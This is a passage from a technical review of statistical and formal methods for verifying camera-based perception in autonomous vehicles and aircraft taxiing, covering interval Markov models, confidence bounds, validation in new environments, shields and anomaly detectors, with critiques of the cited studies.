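The model checker allows the probabilities to differ each time the vehicle returns to a state. The result therefore still holds if the error rate drifts during a run, or if one error makes the next more likely, as long as the chance of each error, given everything that has happened so far, stays within its range. A range of 8% to 12% does not cover, for example, a shadow that makes an error 90% likely to continue into the next frame.

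Ranges that start at zero need extra care. If a vehicle at the edge of its lane has a 1% to 20% chance of recovering at each step, it will eventually recover whichever values apply, but with a range of 0% to 20%, it may never recover. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods for exact probabilities carry over to models whose ranges exclude zero. When ranges include zero, the uncertainty acts like an opponent that can block a transition altogether, and methods for long-run properties need a stricter translation of the specification.

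Cleaveland and colleagues allow only ranges that lie entirely above zero or are exactly zero, because the algorithms they use need a fixed set of possible transitions. This restriction affects perception models because the range for an error not observed in the data always starts at zero. If the property has a time limit, an engineer can replace that lower bound with a tiny positive number and barely change the result.

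### A confidence interval for the final answer

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a tool called FACT. The engineer supplies a Markov chain in which each measured probability is an unknown, along with the property to check, the number of times each outcome occurred, and an error level δ. FACT returns a confidence interval for the probability that the property holds.

Each unknown keeps the same value throughout a run, so the analysis still assumes one fixed distribution but no longer assumes that the engineer knows it exactly. An IMDP also allows the probabilities to change from step to step. Its result is therefore more pessimistic, but it covers more ways perception might behave.

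### From counted errors to a safety guarantee

Peper and colleagues use an IMDP to verify the whole closed loop. Their method has three steps before any test in a new environment:

1. Divide the true states and the estimates into tiles. Run perception many times in each state tile, count how often each estimate occurs, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each.
2. For every pair of a state tile and an estimate tile, apply the controller and the dynamics at the corners and record the smallest and largest movement. Every tile that the vehicle might then overlap is a possible next state.
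3. Use PRISM to compute the lowest probability that a run meets the requirement. This lowest value is called 1 − β.

The abstraction has two kinds of uncertainty. It assigns the estimate a probability within a known range, but it assigns no probability to the tile in which the vehicle lands, so the model checker may pick the worst tile every time.

Their first theorem combines the two results:

Pr over the data [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

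If α = 0.05 and the computed value of 1 − β is 0.69, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 69% of runs are safe.

If the abstraction contains the true system's behaviour, the lowest probability in the abstraction cannot be higher than the true probability. The abstraction contains it with probability at least 1 − α, so the claim is true with at least that probability.

### Does the algorithm justify the confidence level?

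The theorem and its proof in the appendix both assume statistical soundness, so whether the 95% is correct depends on how the ranges are computed. The printed algorithm for computing them leaves several gaps.

If each range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, a model with thousands of ranges probably contains some that are wrong. The usual remedy is to divide α, the allowed probability of error, by the number of ranges, as is done for the cells of a perception contract. The printed algorithm divides α only by the number of possible estimates, which accounts for the ranges within one state tile but not for the number of tiles.

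The waypoint task described below has 576 tiles. Even if each tile independently had a 1% chance of containing a wrong range, the chance that all 576 were right would be 0.3%.

Correcting this would not cost much. In their model of the mountain car, Peper and colleagues use 1,008 state tiles and 11 classes of estimation error, or 11,088 possible ranges. The table shows the upper limit for an error that never occurred, depending on how many ranges must hold together with 95% confidence:

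| Images per tile | One range | 11 ranges (one tile) | 11,088 ranges (whole model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.61% | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.13% |

They collected 100 images per tile, which gives a limit of 5.9% for a single tile. Lowering the limit for the whole model to 5.9% would take 214 images per tile.

A more serious gap is that the algorithm computes ranges only for estimates that occurred at least once in a tile. An estimate with a true probability of 1% has a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 samples, and the printed algorithm then gives it no range. The errors in the waypoint task are Gaussian, so every estimate has a positive probability. A model that excludes the unseen estimates cannot contain that distribution and is therefore, strictly speaking, not sound.

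The second step has a similar weakness. Checking only the corners of a tile is enough if the movement is always largest and smallest there. But a neural network controller might push left at every corner and right in the middle, and checking the corners would miss this.

The text also contains mistakes. The algorithm calculates the movement by subtracting the next state from the current one, then adds the result, which would send the vehicle backwards. A worked example with four samples divides the counts by 11, the number of possible estimates, so its shares add up to 0.36 instead of 1. These look like errors of presentation, but they make the printed procedure unreliable for anyone trying to reproduce it.

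Peper and colleagues tested the abstraction against recorded runs and reported that it covered 100% of them. This supports their list of possible movements but does not test the probability ranges, because a model could include every movement and still assign too low a probability to the dangerous ones.

### The waypoint task

The first experiment uses a simulated agent with no camera. The agent moves across a square 12 units wide and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) without hitting the barriers along two sides of the square. It has fewer than 100 steps to do this, each at most 0.7 units long. It knows its own position exactly, but its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy.

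Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles, each 0.5 units wide, and collected 200 estimates in each. The resulting model had about 16,000 transitions and took two minutes to build on a laptop. With α = 0.05, the proved probability of success was 0.69 from the corner at (0, 0) and 0.79 from (5, 5). The highest of the ten reported values was 0.84, from (7.5, 7.5).

Every run succeeded in simulation. The 99% confidence interval for the true success rate starts at 0.9947, so failures probably occur in at most 0.53% of runs. The proof from (0, 0) allows failures in up to 31% of runs, nearly 60 times as many. The bound is consistent with the simulations, but an engineer who needed a guaranteed success rate of 99% would have to reject the system, even though it appears to succeed that often.

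Much of this pessimism comes from the tiles. The transitions in the abstraction and those in the real system had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.2, which is the number of transitions they share divided by the number that occur in either. Since the abstraction covered all the recorded behaviour, it has roughly five transitions for each real one. The model checker can use the extra transitions to delay the agent or steer it into a barrier.

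Smaller tiles should reduce the problem, and in a separate test the proved probability rose as the tiles shrank:

| Tile width | Proved probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. At a width of 0.5, with the same α and property, none of the ten starting positions exceeded 0.84. Another table gives a lower limit of 0.58 for the waypoint system. The paper does not give the starting position for the tile-size test. It also gives the variance of the training noise as a fixed 0.5 in one place and as a range from 0.5 to 4.0 in another. Either point might explain the difference.

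The results for wide tiles also seem inconsistent with the printed algorithm. If a tile is wider than the agent's longest step, the agent might still be in the same tile after moving. The algorithm would always allow this, and the model checker could keep the agent there until the 100 steps ran out. So the proved probability from any tile outside the goal should be zero for every width above 0.7, but the paper reports positive values for 0.75, 0.8 and 1.0. The software may restrict the agent's movements more than the printed algorithm does. Until someone resolves this, the values of 0.69 to 0.84 in the main table are better evidence that the computation is feasible than that the bound is correct.

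### The mountain car

The second experiment does use images. It uses the mountain car from the work on conformal prediction, with noise added to each picture. The car must reach a position of at least 0.45 within 200 steps.

Peper and colleagues report a proved success probability of 0.9991 from each of two starting states. In one, the car starts at position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07, the highest the simulation allows. In the other, it starts at 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. The track runs from −1.2 to 0.6, so both starts are close to the goal, and the car is already at or near top speed.

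Perception hardly matters from these states. Under the benchmark's standard equations, the car reaches 0.45 in four steps from the first state and three from the second whatever the network outputs, even with the engine in full reverse throughout. The difficult part of the task is building up speed from rest near the bottom of the valley, around −0.5, and the paper gives no proved probability for that.

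The paper identifies scalability as the method's most obvious limitation. With nonlinear dynamics, large tiles make the abstraction too pessimistic, while small tiles make it too big to check. Even the mountain car model, with only two state variables, has about 23,000 transitions. The paper suggests using small tiles only where the extra detail matters.

### Giving unseen outcomes a range

Badings and colleagues address the gaps involving many ranges and unseen outcomes in DARSY, a tool that builds IMDPs for systems with unknown dynamics. DARSY assumes that the controller can observe the true state, so it does not verify perception, but its statistical treatment would carry over.

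It divides the permitted chance of failure by the total number of ranges in the model. The 95% confidence level then applies to all the ranges together, as the soundness argument requires.

Unseen outcomes are harder to handle because their upper limits can add up to a large total probability. Suppose 200 samples leave 50 possible outcomes unseen, and each may have a probability of up to 1.8%. The worst case could then give them a combined probability of 90%, unless the lower limits on the observed outcomes prevent it.

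DARSY avoids this by sampling twice. A small first batch identifies a region that contains the likely next states, and a second batch supplies the counts for the ranges. DARSY groups everything outside the region into a single "sink" state, which counts as a failure and has its own upper limit on probability. The second batch must be independent of the first, because choosing the region and counting outcomes on the same data would underestimate how often outcomes fall outside it.

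An engineer could do the same with a camera. The first batch of images would determine which estimates to list for each tile, and any estimate off the list would count as a failure. But this would require much more data. Suppose the waypoint model had 20 ranges in each of its 576 tiles. With 200 samples per tile in the second batch and no estimates off the list, the upper limit for the sink would still be 6.3% per step. The agent needs at least 18 steps to get from (0, 0) to the goal, so the sink alone could account for a 69% chance of failure. Reducing that 69% to 1% would take about 23,500 samples per tile, or 13.5 million in total. A simulator can easily generate that many noisy numbers, but collecting that many labelled photographs would be much harder.

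DARSY can also group neighbouring states into blocks and put a limit on the probability of each block. This stops the model checker from adding up the upper limits of many unlikely states.

### When the error rate varies within a tile

A Clopper–Pearson interval from one tile describes the average error rate over the positions sampled there, so a vehicle in a particular part of the tile may face a higher rate. For motion, DARSY handles the corresponding problem by using a known limit on how fast the next state can change as the present state changes. Such a limit is usually not available for a network's error rate.

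Cleaveland and colleagues replace exact detection probabilities with ranges for a car that must brake to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. The car's detector either reports the obstacle or misses it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin, dividing the significance level α by the number of bins. They then widen every interval to allow for variation in the detection rate within the bin.

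The first of their two tests uses an artificial detector whose detection probability at a distance of x metres is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

The network detects the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. The average for a bin from 30 to 40 m is 50%. With enough data, the interval for that bin would narrow around 50% and exclude the true rates at both ends.

To correct this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detections at all distances. They measure how much the curve changes across the bin and extend the interval by that amount in both directions. In this example the change is about 24 percentage points, so a narrow interval around 50% becomes roughly 26% to 74%. The interval for a bin from 34 to 36 m is widened by only 5 points. Smaller bins need less widening but contain fewer images, so their intervals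 are wider to begin with.

They prove that the resulting limits on the car's safety hold with the chosen confidence if the detection rate changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. They assume this about the detector and leave its theoretical study to future work. Glare that blinds the camera only between 40 and 42 m could violate the assumption, because the fitted curve can only rise or fall steadily with distance and would smooth over the dip in the detection rate.

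### Results for emergency braking

The second test used YOLO11, a neural network for object detection, in the CARLA driving simulator. The obstacle was a parked red Toyota Prius, and the car had to stop more than 5 m away. To build the perception model, Cleaveland and colleagues drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 m away, and recorded 181,000 detection results. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, to measure how often it failed.

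The car crashed in 330 of the 500 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for its true crash rate. This makes the car a useful test of the method, since a proof of high safety would be plainly wrong.

They compared four ways of building the perception model:

| Perception model | Did its safety range contain the measured rate? |
|---|---|
| Detection frequencies treated as exact | Never |
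| Clopper–Pearson intervals without widening | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals from the logistic curve alone | Not with small bins |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals with widening | At every bin width tested |

The logistic curve alone had worked almost perfectly for the artificial detector because that detector's true detection rate was a logistic curve. YOLO11's detection rate followed one less closely. A method that looks reliable on synthetic perception can therefore fail on a real network.

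The full method was correct at every width in the artificial test too, though its ranges were very wide for large bins. In that test, 70% of the prescribed widening was also enough, but an engineer can't rely on this elsewhere because the proof requires the full widening.

The stated confidence level in the CARLA experiment may not hold. The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent images, but the 181,000 detection results came from only 500 drives. A 5 m bin holds about 4,300 images, or eight to nine consecutive frames per drive. If the frames from one drive always gave the same result, the bin would contain only 500 independent observations, and the correct interval would be nearly three times as wide. The perception data also came from a car moving at 6 m/s, but the braking runs started at 20 m/s, so the model assumes that speed does not affect detection.

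## Checking the assumptions in a new environment and during use

An error limit, a contract or a set of probability ranges describes perception in the conditions the data came from. Before a vehicle moves to a new airport, engineers can gather labelled images there and check whether the network's errors on them fit the model used in the proof. In service, the vehicle can't measure its own errors, so it has to rely on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar image.

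### Comparing new data with the proved ranges

Peper and colleagues offer a way to reuse an existing proof in a new environment. The lower limit on safety that the model checker computed still holds there if the true probabilities of perception errors lie within the ranges in their interval model.

Peper and colleagues use Bayesian statistics because they want a degree of confidence that the new probabilities lie inside the ranges, whereas a conventional hypothesis test would give only a yes or a no. They start with a belief about these probabilities, revise it with the new data, and measure how much of the revised belief lies inside the ranges.

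The belief takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. With K classes of estimation error, the method treats each tile as follows:

1. Begin with a Dirichlet distribution whose K parameters all equal 1, so that every list of probabilities is equally likely.
2. Run perception in the new environment and count how often each class of error occurs in the tile. Adding the counts n₁, …, n_K to the parameters gives Dirichlet(1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_K).
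3. Draw many lists from this distribution by computer. The tile's score is the share of lists in which every probability lies inside its proved range.

The score for the whole system is the median of the tile scores.

### One tile, worked through

Peper and colleagues give example counts for one tile of the mountain car, with positions from −0.30 to −0.25 and speeds from 0.060 to 0.065. The tile has 28 images, which fall into four of the 11 error classes, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7. Adding these counts to the starting parameter of 1 gives those classes parameters of 4, 8, 12 and 8. The other seven classes stay at 1, so the parameters total 39.

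The revised belief lies between the data and the starting assumption. The most common error occurred in 39% of the images (11 of 28), but its expected probability is 31% (12 of 39). The seven errors that appeared in none of the images have a combined expected probability of 18%.

The paper does not give the proved ranges for this tile, but we can work out an upper bound on its score. The original model used 100 images per tile, and if an error never occurred in 100 images, the upper limit on its probability is 5.9%. If the same seven errors were also missing from those images, all seven probabilities stay below 5.9% in only 46% of the draws, so the tile can't score more than 46%, even if perception works exactly as it did before.

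The ceiling depends on the number of new images and on the starting belief:

| New images (none with the seven errors) | Starting parameter for each class | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 46% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 28 | 0.1 | 94% |

A low score can therefore mean either that perception has changed or that the engineer has too few images to outweigh the starting belief. A reliable score requires about as many labelled images per tile as the original model did.

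### Unchanged and shifted environments

The main test used the simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint. Peper and colleagues shifted its estimates of the waypoint by a constant amount and recorded 1,000 runs in each environment:

| Environment | Shift | Successful runs | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shifted (ten environments) | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

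Many cut-offs, such as 0.5, separate the two groups perfectly, but the groups were easy to separate. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as truly different only if its success rate was clearly outside the range that the model checker had computed, 58% to 100%. They left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them with confidence. The agent has to come within 2 units of the waypoint, so in all ten shifted environments it was heading, on average, for a point outside the goal. The experiment provides no evidence on how the score responds to a shift that lowers the success rate from 100% to 90%, which an engineer would also want to know.

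A cut-off of 0.5 may also be too high. In a separate test with four tile sizes, apparently in the unchanged environment, the scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, so this cut-off would have rejected all four. One had the same tile width as the main experiment but scored 0.41.

Peper and colleagues report no such test for the mountain car, the only one of their two systems that uses images. They validated the mountain car model only on images with the same noise level as the original data. In one example image with five times as much noise, the position error was 0.58, but the model's error classes only cover errors up to 0.5.

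With 1,000 runs in the new environment, an engineer could also just count the failures, but the score needs only pairs of true states and estimates. The engineer could collect these while a person drives the vehicle and the network runs in the background, which is safer than letting an untested system steer.

### From the score to a guarantee

The second theorem of Peper and colleagues extends the safety guarantee to the new environment:

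Pr [ Pr over runs in the new environment (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Here 1 − β is the proved lower limit on safety, and 1 − γ is the probability that the new environment fits the model. The printed theorem has the old environment inside the brackets, but its proof uses the new one. For an agent starting at (0, 0), the engineer could claim with confidence 1 − γ that at least 69% of runs succeed.

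The theorem requires every probability in every tile to lie inside its range at the same time, and the median score doesn't measure whether they all do. If the median is 0.78, up to half the tiles can score lower, and some could score zero, including every tile next to a barrier. The algorithm also leaves out tiles that the new runs don't visit.

The method updates each tile's belief separately. If 100 independent tiles each scored 0.78, the probability that all of them fit would be 0.78¹⁰⁰, or about one in 60 billion. Each tile would need a score of about 0.9995 for the joint probability to reach 95%. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest tile score as a more conservative choice than the median, but the joint probability can be far below even the lowest score.

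The practical reason for using the median is that some tiles contain only a few of the new data points and score very low, even when most of the state space fits well. The lowest score then depends mostly on where data are scarce, while the median is robust to such outliers. The median is therefore a sensible alarm, but it is not a valid value for 1 − γ in the theorem, so the guarantee does not follow from the reported scores.

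Even a correct joint score would be a degree of belief that depends on the prior distribution. In the printed theorem, 1 − γ is a frequency over repeated data sets, and a Bayesian calculation doesn't guarantee that frequency.

The check assumes that the dynamics are known, so it would not detect that a wet taxiway has made the steering less effective. Its counts, like a confusion matrix, also don't show whether errors have started to persist from one image to the next. If the score is low, the engineer can keep the vehicle out of the new environment or use the new images to build and verify another model. Peper and colleagues suggest that future validation could focus on the states that matter most to the proof, which would reduce the number of images needed.

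### Rejecting images that the network is likely to misread

During use, a guard can check each image before the controller acts on it. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for TaxiNet from the network's internal activity. They ran the network on 5,554 labelled images and recorded the values of the 160 neurons in the three layers before its output. They counted an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. They then used a decision-tree algorithm to look for patterns of neuron values that occurred only when the estimate was wrong. One resulting rule, which sets limits on the values of seven neurons, matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

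If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts or goes into a fail-safe state. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention slowing down or alerting an operator as other possible responses.

The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 test images, or 82.1%. On the accepted images, heading accuracy was 76%, up from 70%, and position accuracy was 66%, up from 62%. The guard rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading, so it missed about two thirds of the heading errors. It also rejected 840 of the 7,775 images with a correct heading.

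These modest gains matter more over several steps. The rate of the most dangerous heading error, in which the network outputs "left" for an aircraft that points right, fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. By the same calculation as before, the chance of a heading violation within two steps falls from 0.98% to 0.43% in the probability model of taxiing.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that aborts are very unlikely. Their model rejects each image with probability 17.9%, independently of the last, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. But if the first image is rejected because of a shadow, the next will probably show the same shadow. If each rejection had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row would be about 7%. The model also keeps the aircraft still while the system takes new images. A real aircraft moving at 5 m/s would travel 5 m in the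 second it takes to capture ten images at ten images a second.

The rules come from images for which the network's errors were already known. In new conditions, the network could make errors with neuron values that no rule covers, and the study did not test this. The guard also needs access to the network's internals.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Instead of rejecting a doubtful estimate, the system can work out which true states might have produced it. The inverse of a perception contract M lists them:

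M⁻¹(ŝ) = { s : ŝ ∈ M(s) }.

For example, suppose a network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is always between 80% and 120% of the true distance. If the estimate is 24 m, the true distance is between 20 m and 30 m. A cautious controller would act as if the true distance were 20 m.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* develops this idea for adaptive cruise control. The engineer chooses a risk function, and the controller receives the riskiest state in M⁻¹(ŝ) that lies inside the safe invariant. The paper proves that the vehicle stays safe if the true state is always in M⁻¹(ŝ) and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

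The second premise is reasonable for distance, because braking hard enough for a car 20 m ahead is also enough for one 30 m ahead. It is doubtful for lane position. The paper's example measures risk by the distance from the lane's centre, on either side. Suppose the car may be anywhere from 0.9 m left of the centre to 0.6 m right of it. The riskiest state is the one furthest left, so the controller steers right. If the car is actually 0.6 m right of the centre, steering right moves it closer to the edge.

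To build the inverse contract, the researchers used a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of possible answers instead of a single one. They trained and validated it on about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states from the CARLA simulator, in 20 kinds of weather. During a drive, the system queries the network repeatedly and treats the set of answers as M⁻¹(ŝ).

The tests combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With LaneNet and the object detector YOLOv8n, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the other nine stayed safe. Corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car was not safe merely because it drove very slowly.

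In each of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the logged true state fell outside the inverse contract at some point. On separate test data, the contract held for only 91.2% of estimates, so the theorem probably can't explain why most of the safe runs were safe.

The choice of controller also made a large difference. All three controllers used the same perception system and correction, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with a steering method called Pure Pursuit and none with the simplest controller.

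This method makes the car drive more cautiously when many states are possible, but it never raises an alarm, even when the true state is outside the set. It also needs an estimate to correct. In one of the paper's foggy scenes, the detector missed a vehicle, so there was no measured distance to adjust.

### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

A shield, like the safety monitor that Hunt and colleagues use, blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. This is straightforward when the true state is known. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield for a system that has only the network's estimates of the state.

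A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model in which the true state is hidden and the controller receives reports whose probabilities depend on that state. The interval version replaces the exact probabilities of the reports with Clopper–Pearson ranges. The shield uses the model to track how likely each true state is, given all the reports and actions so far.

Their worked example has two states, which could stand for an aircraft left or right of the centre-line. Suppose the probability that it is on the left is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network then reports "left". The probability of that report is 0.7 to 0.9 if the aircraft is on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the aircraft is on the left lies between

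0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87.

If a right turn is safe only from the left side, the shield uses the lower value. With a threshold of 0.6, it blocks the turn. A simpler shield that used the middle of each range would compute a probability of 0.73 and allow the turn.

After several steps, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use linear programming to compute a larger set that contains it, which they call an envelope. Using the envelope makes the shield stricter than necessary but keeps the guarantee sound.

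#### Two kinds of shift

One reason the data behind a perception model can stop matching its use is that a new controller takes the vehicle to different states. Scarbro and Mangal call this control-based shift. The probability of each report in a given state stays the same, but the shift can invalidate a conformal error limit calibrated with the old controller. It doesn't affect the shield, because the shield's probabilities for each state don't depend on how often the vehicle visits that state.

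Deployment shift changes the probabilities of the reports. The shield's ranges protect against this only if the new probabilities stay inside them. The ranges allow for sampling error from a limited data set, but a change in lighting can easily shift the probabilities by more than that. A 95% confidence interval based on 1,000 images would be about four percentage points wide, a small fraction of the difference in TaxiNet's heading accuracy between bright and dark images. If the true probabilities fall outside the ranges, the shield cannot detect it and would keep updating its beliefs with the wrong ranges.

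#### Safe, failed and stuck

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a TaxiNet model with 16 states, in 200 simulated runs of 20 steps each. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, from exact probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
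| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| The full envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |

The envelope gave the best balance, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of the runs. Each shield had only 200 runs, so the envelope's ten-point advantage over a single belief is only slightly more than chance could explain, and its one-point advantage over sampling could easily be chance. When the researchers searched for the worst fixed probabilities inside the ranges, the envelope's failure rate rose only to 27.0%, but 34.5% of runs got stuck. They did not test probabilities outside the ranges.

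They also compared the envelope with a shield based on conformal prediction, using a different set of simulated TaxiNet estimates. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%. The envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. A shield can therefore have a low failure rate largely because it leaves the vehicle stuck.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly as runs get longer. If the threshold is c, and an action that the shield considers safe in a given state really is safe there, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least cᴴ. This bound holds with a chosen confidence over the data. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 36% for c = 0.95 and about 1% for c = 0.8.

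Persistent errors are another weakness. With the middle values from the two-state example, three reports of "left" in a row raise the probability of "left" from 50% to 95%. If a single shadow caused all three, they provide little more evidence than one report, which would raise the probability only to 73%.

When the shield blocks an action, it substitutes a random one from those it still allows. If none is left, the run ends in the experiment. A real aircraft on a taxiway could stop and wait for help, but a vehicle that can't stop safely would need another plan. The envelope also required too much computation to be practical for test problems with 82 and 344 states.

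### Monitoring the conditions

Some proofs cover only a stated set of conditions, and a vehicle can check whether it is still inside that set. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, the set consisted of combinations of ambient light and sun angle. An aircraft can calculate the sun's angle from the time and its approximate location, and measure the ambient light with a light meter. Such a monitor doesn't depend on the camera or on the aircraft's precise position. If it detects conditions outside the set, the aircraft could abandon the landing while it is still high enough to climb away.

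This monitor can detect only the conditions on its list. A dirty lens or new runway markings would change the images without changing either reading. The engineer would also have to convert the simulator's brightness scale into readings from a real light meter, and an error in that conversion would move the boundary. Some alarms would be unnecessary, because a few of the simulated landings under excluded conditions were safe.

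### Detecting unfamiliar images

An anomaly detector can flag unusual images without a list of possible causes. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a DonkeyCar, a small physical robot car that steers by camera. A separate network uses each image to predict the probability that the car will still be safe a short time later. Such predictors are often far too confident in unfamiliar conditions, so Mao and colleagues lower the predictor's confidence when the images look unusual.

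The system measures how unfamiliar its images are with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder learned from normal images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. The system averages the squared pixel error over recent frames and converts it into a score. The score is 0 if the error is at or below its normal average, and reaches 1 at two standard deviations above that average.

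The score controls a correction called temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T. For example, a 95% chance of safety means odds of 19 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the stated probability falls to 81%.

The tests used a physical vehicle and covered darkness, blur, a steering fault and a processing delay, none of which were in the correction's training data. The stated confidence still differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 11.6 percentage points, a clear improvement on the 18.4 points for the best alternative method.

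Mao and colleagues suspected that steering faults and delays would need their own detector, since neither affects the camera. They built one that used steering commands and the car's predicted motion, but it added little to the accuracy of the confidence estimate. A steering fault soon takes the car to places where the camera's view is unfamiliar, which triggers the visual alarm, but only after the car has begun to stray. The separate detector was still useful for recognizing that a problem was a steering fault.

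The method assumes that two disturbances with the same predicted confidence and anomaly scores are about equally dangerous, whatever their cause. That may not hold for blur and darkness, for example. The score also stops rising once it reaches 1, so the calibrator can't distinguish a moderate disturbance from an extreme one.

Temperature scaling changes only the reported confidence, not how the car drives. It can't turn a prediction of "safe" into one of "unsafe", because it moves the probability towards 50% without crossing it. To act on the confidence, the vehicle needs a separate rule, such as slowing down when the confidence falls below 90%.

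An image can also resemble the training images and still cause the network to estimate the vehicle's position incorrectly. An autoencoder trained on pictures that included the aircraft's shadow on sunny afternoons might reconstruct similar pictures well and raise no alarm, even when TaxiNet's position estimates from them were wrong.
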